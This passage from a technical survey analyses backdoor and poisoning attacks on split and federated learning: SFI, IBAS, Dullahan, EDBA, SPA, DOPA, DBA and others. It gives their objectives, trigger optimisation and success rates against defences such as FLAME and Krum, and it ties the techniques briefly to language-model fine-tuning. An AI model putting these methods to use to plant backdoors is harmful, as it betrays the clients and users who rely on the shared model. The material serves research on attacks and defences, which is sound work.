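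The idea resembles an earlier privacy attack called feature-space hijacking, which *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. The server trains a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish the client's embeddings from those of the server's own network. The server then sends gradients that train the client's network to produce embeddings the discriminator can't distinguish from the server's. Once the client's network encodes images as the server's does, the server can reconstruct the client's private images.

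Hijacking the client in this way can damage the main task. The same research group therefore divided the backdoor attack into stages, and Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Chronic Poisoning*, call the result SFI, for steal, finetune and implant:

1. Steal: The client and server train normally. After each client's turn, the server freezes its own layers and trains the surrogate on a small labelled dataset, in which some images carry the trigger and the target label.
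2. Finetune: The server trains its own layers and the surrogate together on the same small dataset, without the client, until they perform well on both clean and triggered images.
3. Implant: The server freezes its layers and the surrogate, and resumes training with the client. It now sends gradients that teach the client to imitate the surrogate.

In the last stage, the client's layers train on two losses:

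$$\log\big(1-D(f_c(x))\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ell\big(f_s(f_c(x)),\,y\big)$$

$D$ is the discriminator's estimated probability that an embedding came from the surrogate. The first loss falls as the client's embeddings become more like the surrogate's. The second is the ordinary classification loss, which keeps the client useful for the main task.

Yu and colleagues found that the client learned only part of the surrogate's sensitivity to the trigger. To compensate, they trained an auxiliary classifier to distinguish the surrogate's triggered embeddings from its clean ones, which pushes the two groups further apart. This raised the attack's success rate on MNIST by about 8 percentage points.

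The client's model learns to encode the trigger without being trained on triggered images, perhaps because it has only a few layers. If its filters learn to respond like the surrogate's to ordinary image patches, they will also respond similarly to a white square.

Yu and colleagues tested SFI with ten clients and a ResNet18, which consists largely of groups of layers called residual blocks. The server had between 500 and 2,500 labelled images. The table gives the results in per cent, and the accuracy figures are for the deeper cut.

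| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with SFI | Success, cut before first block | Success, cut after first block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1 | 94.3 | 88.5 | 92.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.6 | 87.5 | 95.5 | 97.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.9 | 88.2 | 86.8 | 91.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.1 | 51.4 | 89.5 | 91.2 |

SFI was more successful when the client had more layers, a change that had made the surrogate-client attack fail. SFI trains the client's layers to encode the trigger, and Yu and colleagues suggest that a deeper client has more capacity to do so.

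The attack lowers accuracy by about 5 points, and the loss may be much larger in other set-ups. In *IBAS*, Xi, Peng and Tang (2025) ran SFI on CIFAR-10 to compare it with their own attack. With a simple patch as the trigger, SFI succeeded 84% of the time, but main task accuracy was only 39%. With a trigger that slightly warps the image, it succeeded 100% of the time and main task accuracy was 10%, the same scores a model would get by assigning every image to the target class.

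### IBAS: imitating the client

Xi and colleagues leave the client's task alone and train the surrogate, which they call a parrot model, to imitate the client. The server again has the labels:

1. The client and server train normally for ten epochs. After each epoch, the server freezes its own layers, puts the parrot in the client's place and trains it to classify public images.
2. The server adds the trigger to the public images and runs them through the parrot.
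3. In each later batch, the server replaces one of the client's embeddings with a triggered embedding from the parrot, and replaces the corresponding label with the target class.

Freezing the server's layers helps with the problem of feature order. These layers were trained on certain features in certain positions, so the parrot can classify images well only if it supplies similar features in similar positions. Shabbir and colleagues describe a related privacy attack in which the server trains a "pseudo-client" to copy the client's behaviour without knowing the client's structure.

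If the server doesn't know how many layers the client has, it trains parrots of increasing depth. The training loss falls with each added layer until the parrot is as deep as the client, then levels off. Xi and colleagues also measured the attack's success rate when the parrot has the wrong depth. The table gives their results in per cent for four triggers and a client with three convolutional layers.

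| Layers in the parrot | Patch | Faint stripes | Blended image | Slight warp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1 | 19.5 | 10.5 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 94.3 | 94.4 | 71.8 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 71.8 | 84.3 |
| 4 | 98.7 | 99.7 | 80.8 | 85.8 |
| 5 | 90.0 | 98.4 | 91.8 | 84.0 |

A one-layer surrogate did not work for any trigger. Two layers were enough for the patch and stripe triggers, but the warp trigger worked only when the surrogate had at least as many layers as the client's model. A subtle trigger probably changes the embedding only slightly, and a crude surrogate misses that change. Main task accuracy was between 83% and 88% in every case, so a poor surrogate makes the server's backdoor fail without noticeably damaging the model.

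These results also suggest that the backdoor may be mostly in the server's layers. Xi and colleagues say that the altered batches guide the client's layers towards the backdoor task. However, when the server swaps an embedding, the client still applies the returned gradient to its own clean image, the mismatch that Tajalli and colleagues described. The server's layers, by contrast, train directly on the triggered embedding and the target label. If they contain most of the backdoor, the attack works only when the parrot correctly predicts how the client will encode the trigger, which would explain why depth matters so much.

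In the main experiments, the client had 40,000 CIFAR-10 images and the server had 10,000. Xi and colleagues report that the attack still succeeded nearly 90% of the time when the server had only 2,000. They also confirmed that the earlier attacks were weak. With a patch trigger, the surrogate client attack succeeded 12% of the time. The autoencoder attack reached 92%, but main task accuracy fell to 10%, so the model had apparently stopped working as a classifier.

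### Dullahan: changing the server's layers after training

A server in U-shaped split learning can't use IBAS without changes, because it has no labels to replace and its layers don't output a class. Pu and colleagues designed Dullahan for this setting. Their server also follows the protocol throughout training, altering no embeddings or gradients. It only saves the embeddings $e_i$ that the client sends in the last epoch, and carries out the rest of the attack after training.

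The server needs auxiliary data about a tenth the size of the training set: 5,000 images for CIFAR-10, and 6,000 each for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. An earlier version of the paper, *A Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Without-Label-Sharing Split Learning* (2024), calls the attack SBAT. SBAT and Dullahan are the same attack, although Khan and Michalas describe them as two.

#### Fitting the surrogate

Dullahan uses a discriminator, as SFI does, but trains the surrogate instead of the client. The discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an embedding came from the client. It and the surrogate take turns to minimise

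$$\mathcal{L}_D = \log\big(1-D(f_c(x))\big)+\log D\big(\hat{f}_c(x')\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\hat{f}_c} = \log\big(1-D(\hat{f}_c(x'))\big)$$

where $x$ is one of the client's images and $x'$ is an auxiliary image. The server doesn't need to see $x$, because it has already saved the embedding $f_c(x)$. The discriminator learns to tell the two sources apart, and the surrogate learns to produce embeddings that look as if they came from the client.

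Fooling the discriminator is a weaker test than comparing the surrogate with the client's network on the same image, which the server can't do. A surrogate that swapped the client's encodings of cats and dogs might still pass.

To test how closely the surrogate matched the layers it replaced, Pu and colleagues attached it to the trained server layers and the client's last layers. The combined model classified 55.5% of images correctly, compared with 10.1% before they fitted the surrogate and 81.3% for the original model. The surrogate had learned a lot about the client's encoding but was far from an exact copy.

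#### Choosing the embedding elements

The server now has to work out what the trigger, a white 4×4 square, does to an embedding. It runs each of its $n$ auxiliary images through the surrogate with and without the trigger and calculates the average change in each element $j$:

$$r_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\hat{f}_c(\tilde{x}_i)_j-\hat{f}_c(x_i)_j\big|$$

It keeps the positions that change most (50 by default) and records each one's average value when the trigger is present. The following example has two images and four elements.

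| | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | (1, 0, 3, 2) | (1, 4, 3, 1) |
| Image 2 | (2, 1, 3, 0) | (2, 5, 2, 0) |
| Average change | | (0, 4, 0.5, 0.5) |

If the server keeps one element, it chooses the second, whose average value with the trigger is 4.5. It can then imitate a triggered image by setting the second element of any saved embedding to 4.5. In some of the ResNet50 experiments, embeddings had 16,384 elements, so 50 elements are about 0.3% of them.

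#### Finding the target without labels

The server must also determine what its layers should output for a triggered embedding. It runs the saved embeddings through its trained layers and uses K-means, a standard clustering method, to sort the outputs into as many groups as there are classes. On CIFAR-10, the groups closely matched the true classes.

To find which group represents the target class, the server runs its auxiliary images of that class through the surrogate and then through its own layers. It adds up the distances from these outputs to each group's centre and picks the centre $c_t$ with the smallest total, which Pu and colleagues call the target embedding anchor. The server must therefore know the number of classes and be able to recognise auxiliary images of the target class, although fitting the surrogate requires no labels.

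This step can work even with a poor surrogate, because the server only has to choose the right one of ten centres. The CIFAR-10 auxiliary set contains 500 images of each class, so many of a class's outputs can be in the wrong place without changing the choice.

#### Planting the backdoor

The server finally retrains its own layers. Let $o_i$ be the output that the trained layers originally gave for the saved embedding $e_i$, and let $\tilde{e}_i$ be the same embedding with the trigger values inserted. The server minimises

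$$\sum_i \Big(\lVert f_s(\tilde{e}_i)-c_t\rVert_2+\lVert f_s(e_i)-o_i\rVert_2\Big)$$

The first term makes triggered embeddings map to the anchor, and the second preserves the original outputs for clean embeddings. This is the usual two-part backdoor objective, with embeddings in place of images and outputs in place of labels. The client's last layers should then classify a triggered image as the target class, because they receive an output typical of that class.

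The table gives success rates in per cent. For the case where the attacker does not know the client's architecture, Pu and colleagues tested the attack only on CIFAR-10, using surrogates with a different design from the client's model.

| Network | MNIST, known | Fashion-MNIST, known | CIFAR-10, known | CIFAR-10, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 94.2 | 90.4 | 75.4 | About 70 |
| ResNeXt50 | 76.0 | 81.3 | 79.4 | About 75 |
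| VGG16 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 81.4 | Slightly higher than when known |

The attack lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points when the architecture was known and by up to 3.3 points when it was not. Not knowing the architecture therefore made little difference to the attack's success, perhaps because even a surrogate with the right architecture was imperfect. The position of the cut also had little effect in these tests. Pu and colleagues point out that the server can plant the backdoor in its later layers regardless of where the client's part ends.

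The number of chosen elements mattered more in some cases. For ResNeXt50 on MNIST, attack success ranged from about 60% to almost 100% as the number varied between 10 and 100. Too few elements can miss part of the trigger's effect, while too many include some that have little to do with it. A real attacker would struggle to tune this number because they can't run triggered images through the client's layers to see what works.

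A client cannot detect the attack by monitoring the gradients it receives, because nothing unusual happens during training. Pu and colleagues advise clients to check the server's network after training instead. Defences such as *SafeSplit* (Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2025) protect against malicious clients, not a malicious server.

### How surrogate error weakens each attack

The attacks differ in what happens when the surrogate is wrong. The table compares them on CIFAR-10.

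| Attack | How the surrogate and client become similar | Server's auxiliary images | Success (%) | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate client | Both train with the same server layers | 6,250–25,000, labelled | Low in most settings | None to large, depending on $\alpha$ and the network |
| SFI | The client learns to imitate the surrogate | 2,500, labelled | 87–92 | 4–6 |
| IBAS | The surrogate learns to work with the server's frozen layers | 10,000, labelled | 72–99 | 1–3 |
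| Dullahan, known architecture | The surrogate learns to match the client's saved embeddings | 5,000, with the target class identified | 75–81 | About 1 |

In the surrogate-client attack, an error in the surrogate directly affects the backdoor, because the server's layers learn the surrogate's version of the trigger and nothing corrects the difference between that version and the client's.

SFI can correct the difference by changing the client, so the surrogate doesn't have to resemble the original client closely. But it does have to be good at the main task, because the client will inherit its weaknesses. With a small auxiliary dataset, a poor surrogate may therefore reduce accuracy as well as weaken the backdoor. In Yu and colleagues' tests, a larger dataset reduced the damage to the main task.

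IBAS depends on the parrot's embedding of each triggered image, and the parrot's errors affect subtle triggers most. In the published algorithm, the server stops training the parrot when it starts replacing embeddings, but the client continues to learn, so the parrot's embeddings may drift from the client's. The high success rates suggest that the client's encoding changed little after the tenth epoch, at least in these experiments.

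Dullahan averages the trigger's effect over thousands of images, which may explain how it succeeded 75% of the time on ResNet50 with a surrogate that supported only 55% accuracy. The combined model needs a reasonable embedding of each image to classify it correctly, but the server needs only the average effect to plant the backdoor, so errors that vary from image to image partly cancel out. Averaging doesn't help if the surrogate consistently puts the effect in the wrong elements of the embedding.

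The surrogate's task was probably easier in all of these experiments than it would be in practice, because the researchers took the auxiliary images from the same dataset as the client's. Shabbir and colleagues note that attacks on split learning can work with data that are merely similar to the client's. But a hospital's scans may differ from public scans in ways that affect the first layers, and none of these four attacks was tested with auxiliary data that differed in this way.

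The experiments also used small image classifiers trained from scratch. When a client and a server fine-tune a public language model together, a server planting a backdoor may be able to use the published weights as a surrogate instead of building one from nothing. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a privacy attack that uses the published weights to help reconstruct the client's private text, and that relies on the client's layers staying close to those weights. The survey doesn't report a test of using them to plant a backdoor.

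## Optimising a trigger against a shared model that keeps changing

A malicious client in horizontal federated learning has the labels and the whole shared model, so it doesn't need a surrogate. But honest clients dilute its update and then keep training the model without it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that this training continues even after the model is in use.

### Why a backdoor fades

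Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify images containing the trigger as planes. It trains its own copy of the model until the trigger adds 6 points to the plane score. The server then averages this copy with nine other clients' models, in which the trigger adds nothing, so the trigger adds only about 0.6 points in the shared model. If a typical dog image scores 2 points higher for "dog" than for "plane", the trigger is too weak to change the prediction.

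The trigger's small effect then shrinks as honest clients train the shared model. Let $u$ be the change that the trigger makes to the features entering the last layer, and $w$ the weights that connect those features to the score for the class "plane". The trigger adds $w\cdot u$ to the score, and when honest training changes the weights by $\Delta w$, the trigger's effect changes by $\Delta w\cdot u$. With $u=(3,0)$ and $w=(2,1)$, the trigger adds 6 points. An honest update of $\Delta w=(-0.04,\ 0.1)$ reduces this by 0.12, or 2%. The honest clients have never seen the trigger, but their training changes the first weight because ordinary images also use the first feature.

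If each round removes 2% of the trigger's effect, $0.98^k$ of the original effect remains after $k$ rounds. If an attacker got the full 6 points into the shared model, the effect would stay above the required 2 points for 54 rounds, or for about 1,100 rounds if each round removed only 0.1%. An attacker can therefore try to make the trigger's initial effect larger, or choose a trigger that honest updates weaken less.

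### Model replacement and the first adaptive triggers

Bagdasaryan and colleagues' scaled update, called model replacement, makes the effect larger at the start. The attacker trains a backdoored model $X$ and submits a local model $\tilde L$ whose difference from the shared model is

$$\tilde L - G^t = \frac{n}{\eta}\,(X - G^t)$$

Putting this into the averaging rule gives

$$G^{t+1} = X + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{\text{honest } i}\left(L_i^{t+1}-G^t\right)$$

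Near the end of training, the honest clients' changes are small and partly cancel out, so the new shared model is almost exactly $X$. In the ten-client example, the attacker multiplies its change by 10, so the trigger adds 6 points instead of 0.6. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, 8 attackers using model replacement reached 50% backdoor accuracy, while ordinary data poisoning needed 400 attackers to do the same.

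Scaling a malicious update doesn't slow the backdoor's fading, and it makes the update easier to notice. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied malicious updates by 10. The attack succeeded 100% of the time without a defence, but only about 10% when the server limited the size of each update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had anticipated such checks and added a penalty to the attacker's loss for updates that look unusual. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) still describes model replacement as less realistic in practice than sending backdoored updates over several rounds.

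Later attacks changed the trigger as well. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) argued in *A3FL* that earlier attackers had either fixed the trigger in advance or fitted it only to their own data and model, so the backdoor weakened quickly once they stopped attacking. According to *SPA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), A3FL instead optimises the trigger to keep working on a model deliberately trained to unlearn it. In the toy model, this amounts to preparing for the worst $\Delta w$. Honest clients don't know the trigger, so their updates should weaken the backdoor less than this worst case.

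IBA, also from 2023, uses adversarial perturbations as triggers and poisons only selected neurons. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it succeeded 99% of the time without a defence but only 21% of the time against FLAME, which groups updates by direction, limits their size and adds noise. A3FL succeeded 100% of the time in both cases.

### EDBA: separating the backdoor from the main task

Wang and colleagues argue that a backdoor fades because it is too closely tied to the main task, so training on one disturbs the other. A trigger that works like an adversarial perturbation may only push an image across the nearest class boundary. Their attack, EDBA, looks for a trigger $\delta$ that makes the model's output as different as possible from its output for the same image without the trigger:

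$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{x}\cos\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\ f_\theta(x)\big)$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the list of class scores before the softmax. Suppose an image of a dog has scores of $(3, 1, 0)$ for dog, plane and ship. A trigger that changes them to $(2, 3, 0)$ is enough to get the image classified as a plane, but the cosine similarity between the old and new scores is still 0.79. Under EDBA, a trigger that produces $(-3, 2, 1)$ is better because it lowers the similarity to −0.59.

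This objective doesn't include the target class. The attacker introduces the target by adding the trigger to a tenth of its data and changing those labels. It then trains its local model on the usual two-part backdoor objective plus a penalty, $\gamma\,\lVert\theta-\theta^g\rVert$, which keeps the local weights $\theta$ close to the shared weights $\theta^g$ so that the update doesn't stand out. The attacker recomputes the trigger as the shared model changes and replaces the old one if the difference is large enough. For text, where the attacker can't adjust words by gradient, it uses rare words as the trigger and chooses the positions that affect the output most.

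EDBA succeeded 96% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 91% on Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class set of photographs, when one attacker among 200 clients took part every tenth round for 200 rounds. In a separate test against the FLAME defence, the backdoor remained stable for more than 1,000 rounds after the malicious clients left, which they did after 400 rounds. Over the same period, the backdoors weakened for both plain data poisoning and Neurotoxin, an attack that confines the backdoor to weights that honest clients rarely change.

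It is less clear that separation is the reason. EDBA's objective measures how much the trigger changes the output, but not how much honest updates change the trigger's effect. A larger effect would last longer even without separation. In the toy model, a trigger that adds 6 points lasts 54 rounds, and one that adds 20 lasts 113. In Wang and colleagues' results, A3FL matched or slightly exceeded EDBA's success rate in all seven settings, although they describe it as inconsistent under defences. EDBA's clearest advantage was under Krum, a rule that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. Main task accuracy there was 90% with EDBA and 85% with A3FL.

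### SPA: imitating the target class

Zhu and colleagues see a weakness in backdoors that the model handles as a separate task. The model's internal features then differ from those of honest models, and a defender can look for that difference. SPA therefore makes the model's features for triggered images resemble those of the target class.

The attacker doesn't train on changed labels. It compares features, the vectors that the network computes before its final classification, and minimises

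$$\mathcal{L}=W\big(\phi_\theta(x+\delta),\ \phi_\theta(x_t)\big)+\lambda\,W\big(\phi_\theta(x),\ \phi_{\theta^g}(x)\big)$$

Here $\phi_\theta$ gives the features and $x_t$ is a sample from the target class. The first term makes the features that reach the final layer similar for triggered images and planes. The second keeps the features of clean images close to those in the current shared model. $W$ is the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares two groups of vectors by projecting both onto random lines and comparing their sorted positions. For example, if three triggered images land at 1, 2 and 6 on a line and three planes at 2, 3 and 7, the sorted positions differ by 1 each. The groups can match without any triggered image having to match a particular plane.

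A fixed patch is hard to fit into the target class, because nothing about a white square resembles a plane. Before training its local model, the attacker therefore optimises the trigger on the shared model:

$$\min_\delta\ -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\log p_t(x+\delta)\;+\;\frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x_t\in D_t}s\big(\phi_{\theta^g}(x_t),\ \phi_{\theta^g}(x_t+\delta)\big)$$

The first term raises $p_t$, the predicted probability of the target class, on the attacker's own images $D$. (The published formula lacks the minus sign, so it would lower that probability.) The second term measures how far the trigger turns the features of real planes $D_t$ away from their usual direction.

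In the toy model, SPA chooses $u$ to point in the same direction as the features of real planes. Honest clients also train on planes, so their updates should tend to preserve or increase $w\cdot u$.

Zhu and colleagues tested this with one attacker among 100 clients. The server chose ten clients per round, and the attacker could act only between rounds 2,000 and 2,100, so it took part about ten times. On CIFAR-10, SPA succeeded at least 98% of the time, both without a defence and against each of six defences. A3FL did nearly as well in most cases but fell to 54% against BackdoorIndicator, which looks for updates that disturb a small extra task planted by the server. With three attackers, SPA's success rate stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds after the attack ended. A3FL lasted about as long but needed more computation, while the other attacks faded quickly.

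In ablation tests of SPA, using both feature terms with an unoptimised trigger gave 68% success. Optimising the trigger for the target class raised this to 94%, and keeping the features of real planes in their usual direction raised it to 99.9%.

Some of that success may not come from a backdoor. Zhu and colleagues describe the optimised trigger as exploiting a "natural backdoor", a weakness that the shared model has before the attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made a related objection to all pixel triggers in 2018, arguing that an attacker who can edit an image's pixels at prediction time could use an adversarial example and skip the poisoning. Measuring the success rate of SPA's trigger on an unpoisoned model would show how much the poisoning adds.

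EDBA and SPA have partly compatible goals. EDBA moves the features of a triggered dog image away from those of the same image without the trigger, while SPA moves them towards the features of plane images. A triggered dog image with plane-like features satisfies both. The attacks differ in whether the trigger should have features of its own or share those of the target class.

### DOPA: simulating other clients

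A trigger fitted to the current shared model may fail on the next one, because the next one depends on data that the attacker can't see. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DOPA*, deal with this by simulating several directions that training might take:

1. The attacker makes $K$ copies of the shared model.
2. It trains each copy $f_k$ on a different part of its own data, with a different learning rate.
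3. It looks for one trigger that works on all the copies, by minimising the average loss $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \ell\big(f_k(\tilde x),\,t\big)$, where $\tilde x$ is an image with the trigger.
4. It adds this trigger to some of its data, changes the labels and trains its local model as usual.

To find the trigger, the attacker computes a gradient $g_k$ on each copy, showing how to change the trigger to make that copy more likely to answer with the target class. It then measures how well the gradients agree:

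$$C=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\max\left(0,\ \frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert}\right)$$

and updates the trigger by

$$\delta\leftarrow\delta-\eta_\delta\,(1+\lambda C)\sum_k w_k g_k$$

Suppose three copies of the model give gradients $(1, 0)$, $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(-1, 0)$. The first two have a cosine similarity of 0.8. The other two pairs have negative similarities, which count as zero, so the average over the three pairs is $C = 0.8/3$, or about 0.27. With $\lambda=1$, the attacker takes a step 1.27 times the usual size. If all three gradients pointed the same way, the step would be twice the usual size. Agreement between the gradients suggests that a change to the trigger will help on many possible models, not only on one.

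The weights $w_k$ are larger for copies on which the trigger already works well. This makes the search more stable but puts the least weight on copies where the trigger works poorly, which is almost the reverse of A3FL's approach.

Qin and colleagues gave their attacker even fewer chances than Zhu and colleagues did. The attacker was one of 100 clients, and the server was expected to choose it only five times in 50 rounds. The table gives percentage success rates on CIFAR-10, averaged over the next ten rounds. "Uneven data" means that most clients held images from only a few classes. FLTrust compares updates with one the server computes from its own small dataset.

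| Aggregation rule | A3FL, fairly even data | DOPA, fairly even data | A3FL, uneven data | DOPA, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.2 | 100.0 | 17.0 | 100.0 |
| Median of each weight | 13.4 | 99.9 | 1.3 | 76.3 |
| FLAME | 8.1 | 99.1 | 11.8 | 100.0 |
| FLTrust | 25.3 | 46.0 | 2.6 | 37.9 |
| Krum | 11.2 | 42.8 | 70.6 | 46.9 |

Under plain averaging, the two attacks did about equally well on fairly even data, but A3FL mostly failed on uneven data and DOPA did not. Under the median and FLAME, DOPA was far ahead on both kinds of data. Its success rate stayed close to 100% for 2,000 rounds under some defences. Under trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values of each weight before averaging, the backdoor lasted up to 1,200 rounds. DOPA was weakest under FLTrust and Krum, and A3FL beat it under Krum on uneven data. Krum keeps one client's update per round, so a single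 attacker either decides the whole update or has no influence.

All of these attacks address trigger mismatch caused by the model changing after the attacker has made the trigger. DOPA also addresses part of another cause, the attacker's limited view, by simulating the other clients. But the simulations use only the attacker's own data, so they can't include anything that only the other clients have.

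The published success rates of older attacks are an unreliable baseline. With a single attacker on CIFAR-10, A3FL succeeded against FLAME 8% of the time in Qin and colleagues' tests and 99% of the time in Zhu and colleagues' tests. Without a defence, Neurotoxin succeeded 0.8% of the time in Qin's tests and 64% in Zhu's. Both groups used the same network, with 100 clients and ten per round, but Zhu and colleagues gave the attacker about ten chances instead of five and started the attack at round 2,000. A new attack can therefore look much better or only slightly better than an old one, depending on when the attack starts and how many chances the attacker gets.

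### Colour and natural triggers

Qin and colleagues acknowledge that an optimised pattern is unlikely to appear in real inputs unless the attacker can manipulate them. Sunglasses are easier to arrange as a trigger, but the attacker can only choose what kind to wear, not adjust them pixel by pixel.

Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) tested in *Color Matters* whether a trigger's colour alone affects the attack's success. Ten clients trained a model to classify hair in photographs of celebrities as black, blond, brown or grey. Two clients were malicious, and each had 300 images to which an image-editing model had added a face mask or sunglasses. The researchers made black and white versions of each accessory on the same photographs and kept everything else the same. The table gives success rates in per cent. In the last two columns, the server used Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates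 that Krum ranks highest, and the attackers used a stronger training objective.

| Trigger and attack | Black, no defence | White, no defence | Black, Multi-Krum | White, Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, black hair to blond | 84.7 | 91.7 | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| Sunglasses, black hair to blond | 87.9 | 94.1 | 90.1 | 96.9 |
| Mask, blond hair to black | 99.9 | 91.3 | 99.8 | 95.5 |
| Sunglasses, blond hair to black | 96.6 | 93.0 | 97.7 | 94.9 |

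The colour closer to the target hair colour did better in all eight comparisons. Herath and colleagues put the gain at about 3 to 7 points, although the gains in their results range from 2.8 to 14.3. The largest gain is the least certain, because the black mask's 71.8% had a standard deviation of 35 points.

One explanation is that white pixels already count slightly towards "blond", so the backdoor has less to add. SPA creates a similar advantage by optimisation. But every attack went from black hair to blond, so white also contrasted more with the person's own hair, which could also explain the result. An attack from brown hair to black, for example, would help to separate the two explanations.

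The stronger objective comes from *Beyond Corner Patches*, which calls its attack SABLE. It adds two terms to the usual losses on clean and triggered images:

$$\lambda_{\text{sep}}\,\max\big(0,\ \mu-\lVert\phi_\theta(x)-\phi_\theta(\tilde x)\rVert^2\big)+\lambda_{\text{reg}}\,\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}\big(\theta_j-\theta^g_j\big)^2$$

The first separates the features of an image from those of the same image with the trigger until their squared distance reaches a margin $\mu$. The second keeps the set $S$ of trainable weights close to those of the shared model. This resembles EDBA, except that the attacker can't optimise the trigger, so it changes the model to fit the trigger instead.

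In the experiments, two of eight clients were malicious and every client took part in every round. On the hair-colour task with a ResNet18, the sunglasses trigger succeeded 77% of the time under plain averaging without the extra terms and 81% with them. Under Multi-Krum, the extra terms raised success from 52% to 85% but lowered main task accuracy from 90% to 80%. Under FLAME, success was about 60% with or without them. On a traffic-sign task, where the trigger was a small blue cap above a stop sign, the extra terms raised success under Multi-Krum from 63% to 98%.

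These results show that natural triggers can work without pixel optimisation, and that the training objective strongly affects how well they survive a defence. They don't show that sunglasses work better than a corner patch, because the baseline attack apparently used the same natural triggers. The colour study is better evidence that appearance matters by itself. The malicious clients in *Beyond Corner Patches* never left, so its results also provide little evidence about how quickly a natural trigger fades.

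### When an attack survives robust aggregation

Model replacement fails when the server rejects unusual updates, and a weak backdoor fails because honest training overwrites it. Fenaux and colleagues turn these two limits into a general theory, which they call Hammer and Anvil. They describe an attack by how far the average malicious update is from the average honest one:

$$\rho=\big\lVert\,\mathbb{E}[\text{honest update}]-\mathbb{E}[\text{malicious update}]\,\big\rVert_2$$

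The "anvil" is any defence that discards outliers or limits their influence, such as Krum. It stops attacks for which $\rho$ is above some value $\rho_1$. The "hammer" is a defence that repairs the model afterwards, for example by training it further on clean data. It removes backdoors for which $\rho$ is below some value $\rho_2$, since a small change takes little training to undo. An attack can survive both only if

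$$\rho_2\le\rho\le\rho_1$$

If Krum accepts updates up to a distance of 3 and fine-tuning removes backdoors up to a distance of 1, a backdoor at a distance of 2 or 3 survives both defences. If the server improves its fine-tuning to remove backdoors up to 3.5, no distance works for the attacker. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pairs of defences rule out every distance in this way.

To test this, they assumed a very well-informed attacker who knows the defence and sees every honest update before sending its own. Against Krum, this attacker mixes the malicious weights $w_m$ with the honest average $w_b$:

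$$w'=\alpha w_m+(1-\alpha)w_b$$

The attacker then searches for the largest $\alpha$ that Krum still accepts. If the malicious weights are at a distance of 10 and the limit is 3, it uses $\alpha=0.3$. When the server limits the size of updates, the attacker makes its update exactly as large as allowed.

The table shows how many of 20 clients the attacker needed on CIFAR-10. Fenaux and colleagues tested up to eight. The server had 2,000 clean images for fine-tuning, or 4% of the training set. Multi-Metrics scores updates by combining three measures of distance. Median of means averages the updates in small groups and takes the median of those averages.

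| Defence | Attackers needed | Attackers needed when the server also fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 1 | – |
| Size limit | 1 | 4 |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 |
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 |

Combining the two kinds of defence is therefore not enough. Median of means allows only a small change to each weight, but the changes add up. In a model with ten million weights, shifting each by 0.001 moves the model a Euclidean distance of about 3.2, which may be more than fine-tuning can undo.

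"More than 8" means that eight attackers didn't reach the 50% success rate that Fenaux and colleagues used as their threshold, but the attack still had some effect. With eight attackers, the success rate was 14% against FLAME with fine-tuning, 27% against Krum and 36% against Multi-Metrics. Main task accuracy with these defences was 75–80%, compared with 83–85% for attacked models without a defence.

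The theory may not fully cover optimised triggers. Fenaux and colleagues also tested the combined defences against model replacement, Neurotoxin, ordinary data poisoning and an attack that splits the trigger among several clients. None succeeded more than 22% of the time, but the tests didn't include A3FL, EDBA, SPA or DOPA. Fine-tuning removes a weak backdoor by making the model more like one trained only on clean data. If an optimised trigger exploits weaknesses that a clean model also has, it could keep working even when $\rho$ is close to zero.

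## Dividing a trigger among several clients

An attacker who controls several clients in horizontal federated learning can give each one a different part of the trigger. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known attack of this kind, the distributed backdoor attack. In its image experiments, the trigger consists of four short bars near the top left corner. Each of four malicious clients adds one bar to some of its images and changes the labels of those images to the target class. No client trains on all four bars together, but the attacker puts all four on an image at prediction time.

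Xie and colleagues compared DBA with a single attacker who trains on the whole trigger, keeping the total number of altered pixels about equal. They claimed three advantages for DBA:

- **Strength:** When the attackers took part in every round, DBA had a higher success rate on loan records and on three image datasets. The whole trigger also worked better than any single bar.
- **Persistence:** In another test, each attacker sent one scaled-up update and then stopped. After 50 more rounds on MNIST, DBA still succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 21% for the single attacker.
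- **Stealth:** DBA did better against two defences. One was RFA, which replaces the average with an approximate geometric median. The other was FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates keep resembling each other. Under FoolsGold on MNIST, DBA had reached 92% by round 30 and the single attacker 3%.

Xie and colleagues' explanation of the FoolsGold result points to a problem with the comparison. FoolsGold gave each of the four DBA attackers less weight than the single attacker, but their combined weight could still be greater.

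### More attackers or smaller pieces

In the earlier ten-client example, averaging cut the effect of one attacker's trigger from 6 points to 0.6, well below the 2 points needed to change a typical prediction.

| Attackers | What each one trains on | Points added by the whole trigger |
|---|---|---|
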